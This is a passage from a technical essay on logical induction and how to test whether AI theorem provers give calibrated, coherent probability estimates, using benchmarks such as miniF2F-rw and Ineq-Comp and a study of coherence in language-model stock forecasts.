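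The trader must also write its orders in polynomial time, but checking whether the sentences proved so far settle a theorem can take much longer. So on day n it runs each check for only n steps and treats a theorem as open until some check finishes. It may be late to recognize that a theorem has settled, but it never counts an open one as settled. Because it now buys fractions of shares, it keeps its total holdings in open theorems to at most one share. Every listed theorem eventually settles, so the trader always gets its budget back, and its purchases add up to infinity.

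### Late digits of pi and the Benford test

Many lists that can be generated efficiently mix true and false sentences with no quick way to tell them apart. One example is a list of claims that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the position of the digit grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit in time. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a list pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient rule that picks out infinitely many of its sentences, the proportion of true sentences among those picked tends to p, even if the rule uses the market's prices. They prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n then tends to p. For the digits of pi, p is 10 per cent, assuming that no efficient method predicts them.

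The trader that enforces this buys whenever the price is more than a small margin below p. About a proportion p of its shares pay out, so it earns the margin on average. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, since every selection from a list of theorems contains only truths. The formal proof derives it as this special case.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contains an earlier version of the idea. It uses the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3, where each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. With one arrow the number is 3³ = 27, and with two it is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows it is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But it is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or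 about 0.301. With little time to compute, this seems the only reasonable probability to give that the first digit is 1. A program passes the Benford test if its probability that 3 ↑ⁿ 3 begins with a 1 tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

A programmer could pass this test by writing 0.301 into the program, so the paper also defines a general version. A program passes the general version if it finds the right frequency for every list in which simple, fast rules can't pick out a part with a noticeably different frequency. To judge a sentence, the paper's algorithm searches for a simple reference class that contains the sentence and has no simple subclass with a different proportion of truths, then uses that class's proportion as the sentence's probability. It does not try to give coherent probabilities to related sentences.

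Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had separate methods for learning frequencies and for learning logical relations. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes the two as hard to reconcile. Logical induction later achieved both kinds of learning with a single criterion.

### A test on a growing family

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate timely learning with sentences of the form "1 + 1 + ⋯ + 1 is even", where the nth sentence has 2n ones. Lean can check these by direct calculation, so a prover might never reach a size it can't handle. A better family for a test is the identity for the square of a sum:

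(x₁ + ⋯ + xₙ)² = the sum of all the squares + 2 × the sum of the products of all pairs

The right-hand side has 55 terms when n is 10 and 5,050 when n is 100, so the statement is quick to write at any size, but a step-by-step proof gets longer as n grows. Lean has a tactic that proves polynomial identities automatically, so the tester has to ban it or limit its running time.

The tester trains the prover on small instances, then tries it on larger ones with a fixed budget to find the search limit, the size beyond which it almost never succeeds. The tester also records the prover's estimate at each size before any search. Each true instance needs a matching false one, made for example by changing one of the 2s to a 3, because otherwise a prover that gives 0.95 to every tidy-looking identity would pass.

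The estimate has to be the probability that the statement is true, because the prover's estimate of its own chance of proving it ought to fall towards 0 beyond the search limit. For example, if the limit is at n = 40, a prover tested at n = 80 should expect to fail even when it is confident that the statement is true.

| Estimate for the true instance | Estimate for the false twin | Interpretation |
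|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.04 | Pass: the prover has learned the pattern beyond the sizes it can prove |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | Fail: the estimate depends on the form of the statement, not its truth |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | Fail: the estimate follows the prover's success in search |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Fail: the prover has learned nothing about instances of this size |

The theorem allows any finite delay, so one failure does not violate it, and the tester should repeat the measurement on later saved copies of the prover. If the search limit rises from 40 to 60 to 90 over three copies while the largest size with good estimates rises from 40 to 150 to 600, that is what we would expect from a reasoner that learns patterns before it can prove them. If the two numbers rise together, the estimates add little to what the proofs already show.

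A language model may also have read the general identity in a textbook, and then a high estimate at n = 80 is recall or a one-step deduction. To avoid this, the tester can write a new program whose outputs follow a hidden rule, then use statements about those outputs as the test family.

The frequency test has the same problem. A model that assigns a 10 per cent probability to a late digit of pi being 7 may be repeating a figure from its training data, which is close to having the figure programmed in. A tester could instead write a program that scrambles its input through many rounds and outputs a remainder from 0 to 6. If the scrambling is good, the claim that the output is 0 or 1 will be true for about two inputs in seven. The prover is given the results for small inputs and has to assign the claim a probability near 0.29 for inputs too large to run.

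### What AlphaProof's training on variants shows

AlphaProof's extra training on variants of a hard problem provides some evidence about whether provers generalise from easier instances to harder ones. This training solved a further 15 per cent of the problems on two benchmarks. The variants, which Hubert and colleagues number in the millions, act as a curriculum for one problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that this training uses only the target problem and its variants, not the 80 million general statements from the main phase.

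AlphaProof also solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including Problem 6, the hardest that year. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had together solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal standard. The result took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

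The benchmark gain shows that learning transfers between related statements, since a network that could not prove the target became able to after practising on statements near it. Provability induction instead requires confidence in the target before anyone has proved it. A prover could get better at choosing tactics for a family of problems without its estimate for the hardest one rising, and we can't tell from a count of solved problems whether this happened. The gain also covers only targets that AlphaProof went on to prove, so it doesn't address AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's doubt that learning from sentences a system can check carries over to those it can't.

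The tester could extend the same procedure by saving the critic's value for the target and for its negation every hour during training on the variants. If the value for the true statement improves well before the prover finds a proof, and the value for the false one does not, the prover is learning in something like the way the theorem describes. It would also help to choose variants that grow in size, since variants around one target can't show how far the learning extends.

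### Timeouts and late answers

Failing to find a proof within its time limit gives a prover very little evidence about whether the statement is true. In logical induction, a sentence's price does not fall towards 0 merely because time passes without the deductive process settling it.

Training often works differently. GPT-f's critic, for example, learned from labels that put false goals in the same class as goals on which the search ran out of steps. Suppose a prover tries the first hundred sizes of a family of true identities, proves the smallest 40 and times out on the other 60. A critic trained on these labels will learn that large instances fail and give size 200 an estimate near 0. That estimate predicts the next search well, but it is far too low as a probability that the identity is true, and more training on the same labels will push it closer to 0.

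A logical inductor's prices stay near 1, which suggests a direct check for this problem. The tester records the prover's estimate for a large true instance, lets the prover search for a proof and fail, trains it on the outcome, and records the estimate again. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, the training has made the timeout count as evidence of falsehood. A failed search is some evidence against a statement that should have a short proof if it is true, but hardly any against the eightieth member of a family whose proofs keep getting longer.

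The critics in AlphaProof and NanoProof avoid the false label because they learn only from successful proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) describes a design that has no critic and trains the model directly on Lean's verdicts on whole proofs. Without a critic there is no misleading estimate, but a tester has to get a probability some other way.

A better labelling rule would mark a statement true when Lean accepts a proof of it, mark it false when Lean accepts a proof of its negation, and leave it unlabelled otherwise. AlphaProof's main training already tries to prove or disprove each statement, so the necessary data exist, but the settled statements are not a random sample of all statements. The false version of the identity is easy to refute at any size, by setting the two variables with the wrong coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0, while the true version needs a long proof.

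Suppose a prover attempts 100 general claims, of which 50 are true, and within its time limit it refutes 40 false ones and proves 10 true ones. Only 20 per cent of the settled claims are true, so a critic that learns from them will tend to give new claims a probability of about 0.2, when the correct probability is 0.5. Of the 50 claims still open, 40 are true, so the correct probability for those is 0.8. Goals the prover never attempts get no label under any rule.

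Waiting for more answers helps, but late answers cause another problem. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a learner that has to predict the results of large computations from the results of smaller ones, so the wait for each answer keeps growing and some answers never come. The paper shows how comparing forecasters by their total or average loss, as learning algorithms usually do, can go wrong.

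In their example, a forecaster predicts one fair coin flip once, a second 10 times, a third 100 times and a fourth 1,000 times, seeing each result only after making all the predictions for that flip. The best probability is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 points per prediction under squared error, or about 278 points over all 1,111 predictions. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing when a coin lands heads and one point per prediction when it lands tails. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111 points and looks much better than the forecaster who says 0.5. If it lands tails, the gambler has lost at least 1,000 points and looks much worse. As the pattern continues, the lead keeps changing forever, because each new coin gets more predictions than all the earlier ones combined.

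Their solution is to compare two forecasters only on a set of predictions in which each was made after the result of the previous one arrived. In the coin example, a thousand predictions about the same coin then count as one. They prove that an algorithm built on this rule converges to the best possible predictions on any part of the sequence where at least one of its experts already makes them, as long as the results of that expert's predictions eventually arrive. They call their bounds on the convergence time very weak.

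The same rule makes sense for provers. A thousand goals might all time out because they need the same missing lemma, and all succeed soon after the prover finds it. Whoever trains or tests the critic should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. The trader in the proof of provability induction similarly keeps at most one share open, which limits what it can lose before any of its bets settle.

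### Statistical provability

In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) define statistical provability as the probability that a prover finds a verified proof within a fixed number of calls to the proof checker, averaged over the problems it receives. They analyse a prover that scores each candidate step by the estimated chance that the best possible continuation would finish the proof in the remaining calls, and always takes the step with the highest score.

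Their main theorem limits how far this prover can fall short of the best possible one. If every score is within ε of the true value, then

best possible success rate − this prover's success rate ≤ 2 × ε × average number of calls

where the average includes attempts that run out of budget. With scores accurate to 0.01 and an average of 20 calls, the prover loses at most 40 percentage points. At 50 calls the limit reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing, so the bound is most useful for provers that finish quickly.

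The error ε has three sources: the model's limits, gaps in the training data and noise in the labels. Sonoda and colleagues estimate that, ignoring the model's limits, ε shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of labels and d is roughly the number of dimensions in which the relevant proof states vary. If d is 8, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many labels.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The training examples must be independent and must cover the whole region of proof states and steps that the prover will visit, and this region must always include a best step. States that are close together in the model's representation must have similar chances of success. The labels must be right on average about the best possible continuation. When a search runs out of budget, the label of 0 is correct only if no proof exists within that budget, but real searches miss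 some proofs that exist. Sonoda and colleagues call this condition idealised and count the resulting bias as part of ε.

The proof checker is deterministic, so the best possible chance of success from any state is 1 if a short enough proof exists and 0 otherwise. To meet the condition on nearby states, the model's representation must therefore keep provable and unprovable states well apart, even when they differ by a single coefficient, as the identity and its false twin do.

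This theory concerns a prover's success at finding proofs, while logical induction concerns estimates of whether statements are true. If a prover has trained on identities with up to 40 variables, one with 80 variables may lie outside the region that the training data cover, where Sonoda and colleagues note that their bound does not apply. If the shortest proof is also longer than the budget allows, the best possible success rate is 0, so a prover that has learned nothing about large identities does as well as any other. Provability induction applies to the 80-variable identity as a member of an efficiently generated list, with no assumption about how problems are distributed, but it doesn't give a time by which the estimate must be right.

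Sonoda and colleagues propose estimating the quantities in their bound from records of real proof searches. Doing this for a family of identities of increasing size would show the size at which the training data stop covering the states the prover reaches. A tester could then compare that size with the one at which the prover's estimates start to go wrong.

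## Testing whether estimates for related goals agree

A prover's estimates can each be plausible and still be inconsistent with each other. If the prover gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, at least one estimate is too high as a probability of truth. Such tests don't require knowing whether the statement is true, so they also work on open problems and on goals that no search has settled.

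### Coherence in the limit and on time

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges over time. If the price of some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. That trader would exploit the market, which a logical inductor does not allow. The same argument works for any two prices, however close.

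The limiting prices are also coherent. If the axioms prove that A and B cannot both be true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. Otherwise, once the deductive process had listed the relation, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive side every day, making a profit each time that does not shrink to zero.

Coherence in the limit barely constrains the estimates made on any particular day. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Uniform Coherence* that a program could give a claim about a computation an arbitrary probability until it had run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1. Its probabilities would be coherent in the limit but useless while the question was open. Their example is a slow program f that, on each input, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true, so their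 probabilities should add up to at most 1 even before anyone has had time to run f on n.

Their stricter condition is uniform coherence, also known as inductive coherence. It applies to a program that assigns every sentence a probability on each day n, and it has three parts:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If an efficient program lists sentences, each of which provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
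- If an efficient program lists groups of three sentences, with provably exactly one true sentence in each group, the probabilities of the nth group on day n tend to a sum of 1.

As in provability induction, only the listing has to be fast.

Most of the argument relies on the third part. If Aₙ and Bₙ are provably equivalent, then exactly one of Aₙ, not-Aₙ and a contradiction is true, and so is exactly one of Bₙ, not-Aₙ and a contradiction. The probabilities in each set tend to a sum of 1, and the two sums differ only in their first term, so the probabilities of Aₙ and Bₙ must approach each other. If Aₙ instead provably implies Bₙ, then exactly one of Aₙ, "Bₙ but not Aₙ" and not-Bₙ is true. Since the probabilities of Bₙ and not-Bₙ also tend to a sum of 1, the probability of Bₙ eventually exceeds that of Aₙ by roughly the probability of "Bₙ but not Aₙ", which can't be negative.

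Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if an efficient program lists sentences no two of which can both be true, the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n tends to 0. Logical induction, which came later, also covers efficiently listed relations, including mutual exclusivity and groups with exactly one true member.

Like provability induction, these theorems put no bound on how long agreement takes, so the most informative test would be whether disagreement over a family of statements shrinks as a prover trains. Most of the available evidence is instead about how often provers find proofs, measured once after training has finished.

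### Equivalent statements

To test equivalence, the tester collects estimates for two statements that Lean has shown to imply each other. The bet, as with a sentence and its double negation, is to buy half a share of the statement with the lower estimate and sell half a share of the other. The guaranteed profit is half the gap between the estimates.

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues built a benchmark of such statements, miniF2F-rw, in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 rewrites of each of the 488 problems in MiniF2F. They threw out rewrites that changed the difficulty artificially, for example by writing 1 as the factorial of 0, and kept those for which Lean accepted a proof that the rewrite and the original imply each other. The benchmark has 5,726 statements. In one, the assumption x² + 4x + 4 < 20 becomes (x + 2)² < 20,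 and the goal changes from proving that a set's size equals 2 to proving that 2 equals the set's size.

A fixed list of standard tactics, or a learned prover with at most eight attempts per step, proved most of these equivalences. This makes the benchmark fair in one important respect, because recognizing that the two versions are equivalent shouldn't require much mathematics.

They then compared making every attempt on the original wording with making every attempt on one rewrite chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within eight attempts. The last three provers write out informal reasoning before the Lean proof.

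| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewrite | Test, original | Test, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, reasoning | 81.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, reasoning | 73.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 66.5 |

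Every prover does worse on the rewrites. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without reasoning loses 7.3 points on the validation problems but only 2.0 on the test problems. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the difference to developers using validation scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that suit the validation wording. The reasoning provers lose 1.6 to 2.5 points on the validation problems, much less than the others. Their advantage is less clear on the test problems, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B loses slightly more with reasoning than without.

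These figures understate how much a prover's success rates disagree. Rewrites that are much harder for the prover and rewrites that are much easier cancel out in the average. Counting a problem as solved after any success in eight attempts also hides large differences, since a success rate of 0.5 per attempt gives a 99.6 per cent chance of solving the problem. A statement with a rate of 0.5 and a rewrite with a rate of 0.9 would look almost identical in the table, but a bettor who could trade at those rates would be guaranteed a profit of 0.2 per share. On single attempts, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B falls from 67.4 to 62.7 per cent on the validation problems, about twice its loss at eight attempts.

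*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller benchmark that changes the wording more drastically. It contains 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, 30 of which experts reworded. One problem describes a triangle as the set of all weighted averages of three points, and its rewording describes it as the smallest convex set containing them. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in the original wording and none only in the new one. The corresponding counts were four and none for DeepSeek-R1, two and one for GPT-5.4, and four and two for several other provers.

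If a model were equally likely to fail on either wording, a split of six to none in favour of the original would happen by chance once in 64 times. That is weak evidence when fourteen systems took the test, especially since they share problems and in some cases parent models, so their results are not independent. The split is in the same direction as the result on miniF2F-rw. However, the two descriptions of the triangle are equivalent because of a theorem about convex sets, so a prover that treats them differently may be missing some mathematics and not just reacting to the wording.

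### When 0 out of 64 and 16 out of 16 are both right

In several cases, Olejniczak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts on the original statement but succeeded on half or even all of its 16 attempts on a rewrite. Chance cannot explain the extreme cases. If both versions had the same success rate, the probability of getting 0 out of 64 and 16 out of 16 would be less than one in 10¹⁷, even at 0.2, the rate that makes this result most likely. In these cases, the success rate is probably below 0.05 for the original and above 0.8 for the rewrite.

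If we read the success rate as the prover's belief that the theorem is true, these two estimates are about as incoherent as a pair can be. A bettor could get half a share of the original for free, sell half a share of the rewrite at a dollar per share, and earn 50 cents whether or not the theorem is true.

If we read the estimates as forecasts of the prover's own search, their disagreement is not an error, because the prover may never try rewriting the statement. A forecaster who gave the prover a 0.01 chance of proving the original and a 0.99 chance of proving the rewrite would be forecasting very well.

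The second reading is better here because a success rate measures what the model does. These results show that whether the prover finds a proof depends heavily on wording, which matters a great deal to anyone using it, but they don't show that the prover believes one version and doubts the other. Showing that would require a number meant to estimate whether the statement is true, such as the prover's answer when asked directly whether it holds.

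Even on the search reading, dependence on wording is a defect by one standard. If a tactic turns statement T into statement T′, then putting that tactic before any proof of T′ gives a proof of T. Olejniczak and colleagues define proof equivariance as the requirement that a prover, after opening a proof of T with that tactic, gives each continuation the same probability it would have as a proof of T′. A prover that samples one tactic at a time from the current proof state alone meets this requirement automatically, because its input is the same whether it reached T′ through a tactic or started there. A search with a limited budget can violate the requirement, because it may reach T′ and never return to it. Whole-proof models aren't guaranteed to meet it either, because their input is the text of the statement.

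Equivariance still doesn't require T and T′ to have the same success rate. A prover that almost never opens with the useful tactic will rarely prove T, even if it proves T′ easily. Olejniczak and colleagues call the further condition of equal success on equivalent statements "success invariance", and it is the one the provers in their experiments fail.

### Pooling attempts over rewrites

A prover can come closer to success invariance without any retraining if it divides its attempts among several rewrites and accepts a proof of any of them. Lean turns that proof into a proof of the original statement by way of the steps that produced the rewrite. With m attempts on each of K rewrites, whose success rates are s₁ to s_K, the chance of at least one proof is

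1 − (1 − s₁)ᵐ × (1 − s₂)ᵐ × … × (1 − s_K)ᵐ

Suppose the success rate per attempt is 0.02 on the original goal and 0.5 on one rewrite of it. Eight attempts on the original give a 15 per cent chance of a proof, and eight on the rewrite give 99.6 per cent. Four attempts on each give 94 per cent, whichever wording the user starts with, as long as both lead to the same pool of wordings.

Olejniczak and colleagues prove that the pooled success rates for equivalent statements converge to the same value as the number of rewrites and the number of attempts on each grow without limit, assuming both statements eventually lead to the same rewrites. That value is 1 if the prover has any chance of proving some rewrite in the pool and 0 otherwise, so this kind of agreement is rather crude. They note that repeated attempts at the original statement also drive the chance of success to 1 whenever its success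 rate is above zero. In practice, pooling makes better use of a limited budget.

They also prove that spreading a fixed budget over more rewrites never lowers the expected chance of success. The proof assumes that the versions' success rates are independent draws from one distribution, so nobody can predict which wording will work best. Real provers tend to do better on the original wording, which breaks the assumption and probably explains why pooling doesn't always help.

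With 64 attempts per test problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solves 66.8 per cent from the original wording, 64.8 per cent from one random rewrite and 68.8 per cent from a pool of eight certified rewrites. The corresponding figures for Goedel-Prover-SFT are 57.8, 55.2 and 57.4 per cent, so for this model the pool does better than a random rewrite but slightly worse than the original.

The second version of the method generates its own rewrites of each problem it receives by applying reversible lemmas from Mathlib. It keeps the seven rewrites whose statements have the highest average token probability under the prover. This score stands in for the success rate, which would take a lot of computation to measure. The score depends on wording by design, so the method uses the prover's sensitivity to wording to compensate for that sensitivity.

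A tester could apply the idea to a critic by averaging its scores over a fixed set of rewrites. All statements that share the set would then get the same estimate, so the equivalence test could no longer fail. Averaging would not enforce other relations, such as the one between a statement and its negation. If a critic gives 0.7 to every wording of A and 0.6 to every wording of not-A, the averages are still 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to more than 1.

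### Negation and the unprovable statements in MiniF2F

The negation test checks the sum of the estimates for a statement and its negation. It is easy to run, since Lean can negate any statement, but nearly all benchmarks contain only statements that their makers believe to be true. A prover that rates everything highly does well on such a benchmark because it is not tested on the negations.

Mistakes in MiniF2F create some natural exceptions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared each formal statement with the competition problem it was meant to express, and corrected more than 300 of them. Sixteen had no proof as written, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. A prover can therefore find valid proofs for at most 472 of the 488 original statements, or 96.7 per cent, and any higher valid score must come from a corrected copy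 or from part of the benchmark.

The faulty statements suit a negation test because each has a corrected version that looks almost the same. A tester would collect estimates for the faulty statement, its negation and the corrected statement. If the prover's estimates depend on content, the corrected statement should get a high estimate and the faulty one a low estimate, but if they depend on appearance, the two will be about equal. Pairing a true identity with a similar-looking false one tests the same thing, but here people made the errors by accident.

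The tester would first need Lean proofs of the negations. A statement that lacks a proof doesn't always have a disproof, but a missing assumption often allows a simple counterexample. Sixteen cases are also too few for precise measurement, so they would serve best as a check on a larger set made by deliberately damaging true statements.

### Conjunction and provers that multiply scores

GPT-f multiplies the scores of the goals that a tactic produces. If a and b are the estimates for two goals A and B, the laws of probability only require that the estimate for "A and B" lie between a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is larger) and the smaller of a and b. The product ab always lies in this range. It can't be negative or exceed a or b, because both numbers are between 0 and 1, and ab − (a + b − 1) equals (1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative. A tester who looks only at a, b and ab will therefore never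 find a set of bets that guarantees a profit.

The same is true of any number of goals as long as they are logically unrelated. Suppose we toss a separate weighted coin to decide whether each goal is true. This defines a probability distribution in which the probability of any conjunction is the product of its goals' probabilities, and no bettor can be sure of a profit against a probability distribution.

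Multiplying the critic's scores can give inconsistent estimates when goals share content. Suppose a proof needs the same lemma twice and the critic scores the lemma at 0.8. Multiplying gives the pair a score of 0.64, so a bettor could buy half a share of the pair for 32 cents, sell half a share of the lemma for 40 cents, and keep 8 cents whether or not the lemma is proved.

The error grows quickly with the number of goals. Suppose ten goals all follow from one lemma, and the critic gives 0.8 to the lemma and to each goal. If the lemma is true, all ten goals are true, so the estimate for the set must be at least 0.8, but the product is about 0.11. The guaranteed profit is about 35 cents per share. The prover would abandon a promising step because it led to many similar goals.

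Goals that share an undecided quantity can cause the opposite error. Suppose a prover tries to prove the false statement 3 < 3 through an intermediate number, which gives the goals 3 < ?m and ?m < 3. Each is easy alone, so a critic that scores them separately might give each 0.9 and the pair 0.81, but no number satisfies both.

AlphaProof's rule avoids the double counting because it takes the longest branch instead of multiplying. Two copies of a goal that needs ten more tactics have a combined value of −10, the same as one copy. But ten unrelated goals of that length also have a combined value of −10, even if each carries a separate risk of failure.

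When estimates forecast whether a prover will find a proof, the right way to combine them depends on how the prover searches. Suppose a goal requires proving two copies of the same lemma, and the prover succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts. If it attempts each copy from scratch, it will prove both 64 per cent of the time, so multiplying the two estimates is correct. If it stores the first proof and reuses it, the chance of proving both is 80 per cent.

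*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of inequalities, comes close to testing this directly. It starts from 75 introductory olympiad inequalities, each with a human-written Lean proof. Each variant in one set is the sum or product of two copies of an inequality with different variable names. Anyone who can prove the original can prove the variant by repeating the proof for each copy and combining the results.

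The provers did surprisingly poorly at this. On the 25 problems that use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover solved 80 per cent of the originals within 3,200 attempts and 44 per cent of the doubled versions. Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 barely exceeded 5 per cent on the doubled versions.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did better, perhaps because its training taught it to break problems into parts. On the problems it could solve at all, its average success rate fell from 50 per cent on the originals to 25 per cent on the variants. We would expect the same drop from a prover that had to succeed twice independently, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the match may be a coincidence, since the 25 per cent also covers variants that aren't doubled, and the two averages may not cover the same problems.

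A reader who accepts the original inequality should be at least as confident in the doubled version. Zhao and colleagues report that o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model working in ordinary language, reliably splits such composed problems into parts and solves them, and that most of its failures come from slips on the individual parts. This suggests that the provers have trouble writing the formal proof rather than recognising that the combined statement holds. It also gives reason to expect that a model's stated belief will differ from its success rate on such problems.

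### Implication

Once Lean has checked that A implies B, a bettor is guaranteed a profit if the estimate of truth for B is lower than the one for A. The profit is again half the gap between the two estimates.

A prover's search produces many implications for this test. Whenever a tactic turns one goal into another, it also produces a proof that the new goal implies the old one, so the estimate for the old goal should be at least as high. Suppose a critic gives 0.3 to a goal and 0.9 to the goal that a single tactic produces from it. A bettor who treats these scores as prices can buy a share of the old goal and sell a share of the new one for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.6. The old goal can consistently score higher than the new one, because a tactic can discard information that the proof needs. Olejniczak and colleagues give the example of a step that weakens the hypothesis x > 1 to x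 > 0.

Search is partly meant to find such gaps. When it passes the score of 0.9 back up the tree, it raises the value of the earlier goal and removes some of the incoherence. Taking the best branch's value closes the gap, while averaging over all the branches tried can leave the earlier goal's value well below that of its best successor. A tester can therefore measure the guaranteed profit on the same pairs before and after the search, using logs that step-by-step provers could easily save.

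The original inequalities also imply the other variants in Ineq-Comp, which Zhao and colleagues made by replacing each variable with an expression, such as its square. Each variant is a special case of its original, so it is at least as likely to be true. The 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover solved 64 per cent of these variants for the means inequality, compared with 80 per cent of the originals. Performance on the variants remained poor even when the prompt contained a formal proof of the original inequality, which a prover could have applied directly.

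Training on more variants has helped only partly. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on composed problems improved results on inequalities seen in training but not on new ones. Another team trained EvolProver on statements rewritten according to common symmetries. In the comparison by Olejniczak and colleagues, it solved 52.2 per cent of the Ineq-Comp originals and 34.0 per cent of the variants within 32 attempts, so its score on the variants was 65 per cent of its score on the originals. The figure for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was 54 per cent.

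This ratio is a poor measure of agreement by itself, because a prover could raise it by getting worse at the originals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 34.8 per cent of the variants, slightly more than EvolProver, and its ratio was worse only because it also solved more of the originals. With 64 attempts, pooling over rewrites did raise DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on the variants, from 37.3 to 45.5 per cent, while its score on the originals fell from 66.7 to 64.7 per cent.

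In the corrected MiniF2F, some implications run in the opposite direction. Some of the original formal statements were easier than the problems they represented, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. The faithful version implies the easier one, so coherence allows a lower estimate for the faithful version. Ospanov and colleagues found that leading provers did much worse once the full difficulty was restored, but a bettor could not exploit that drop. A drop in score from one statement to a related one is therefore evidence of incoherence only when the second follows from the first.

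### What stock forecasts show about general models

The most careful measurement of guaranteed profit so far uses stock returns rather than mathematics. Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen language models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Four ranges cover all possible returns, and combining them gives 14 events, including the complement of each. The sample had 100 stock-day pairs, and the models answered each question in a separate session, without seeing their other answers.

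The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.002 per share, so changing each probability by about 0.2 percentage points would have made its answers coherent. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, so some of its probabilities were off by about 20 points. Accuracy varied much less between models than coherence did, but the two rankings largely agreed (rank correlation 0.91).

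GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when questions linked several events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about both at once raised the average profit, their measure of incoherence, by about 0.0024, which was more than the entire profit on the basic questions. Adding events can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets of equal size and found that those with tighter logical connections still gave higher profits.

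Details with no bearing on the forecast mattered too. Telling the model, for example, that the user was feeling optimistic, or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, raised the profit about tenfold. Even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning had a measurable effect. Averaging five answers to the same question helped little, because all five were identical 95 per cent of the time. The incoherence was therefore mostly systematic, not random.

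Asking about all 14 events in one query brought the profit close to zero. The model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when the related questions appeared together, but it didn't when each came in a separate query.

Andrews and Sarkar say that their results give no direct evidence about other domains, and mathematics differs from stock forecasting in ways that call for caution. The relations between ranges of returns are obvious, while relations between theorems may take work to find, so a model that is coherent about stocks could easily be incoherent about theorems. The stock models also gave explicit probabilities, whereas a prover's critic produces a score for guiding a search. Finally, the stock questions are about future events that no amount of reasoning could settle, so even with unlimited computing power a forecaster would give intermediate probabilities, while a mathematician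 would give 0 or 1 to every statement that has a proof or a disproof.

The experiments' method carries over to critics more easily than their numerical results do. Critics usually score each goal separately, much as the models answered each question in a separate session, so researchers could test whether a critic gives more consistent scores when it sees all the goals from a tactic together. The coffee experiment can also be adapted to Lean. A tester can add an irrelevant assumption to a goal, such as the existence of some unused number, and check whether the critic's estimate changes. Lean can prove the old and new statements equivalent in one or two steps, so any change in an estimate of truth is incoherent.

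## Testing whether simple betting rules can profit from a prover's estimates

A critic can have coherent estimates and still lose money to a bettor who notices a pattern in the results. Suppose it gives 0.3 to every inequality in some collection and 0.7 to each negation, and 60 per cent of the inequalities turn out to be true. Each pair of estimates adds up to 1, so betting on a pair can't guarantee a profit. But a bettor who buys one share in every inequality, each paying $1 if the inequality is true, spends 30 cents a share and collects 60 cents on average. Any single purchase can lose money, and the bettor only needs to know that the critic's estimates for these inequalities are too low.

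Logical induction also rules out exploitation by traders that take risks but bound their losses, for example by keeping few bets open at a time. This requirement is stronger than coherence, and it takes more work to test because the tester has to find out which statements are true or which ones the prover can prove.

### Unbiasedness

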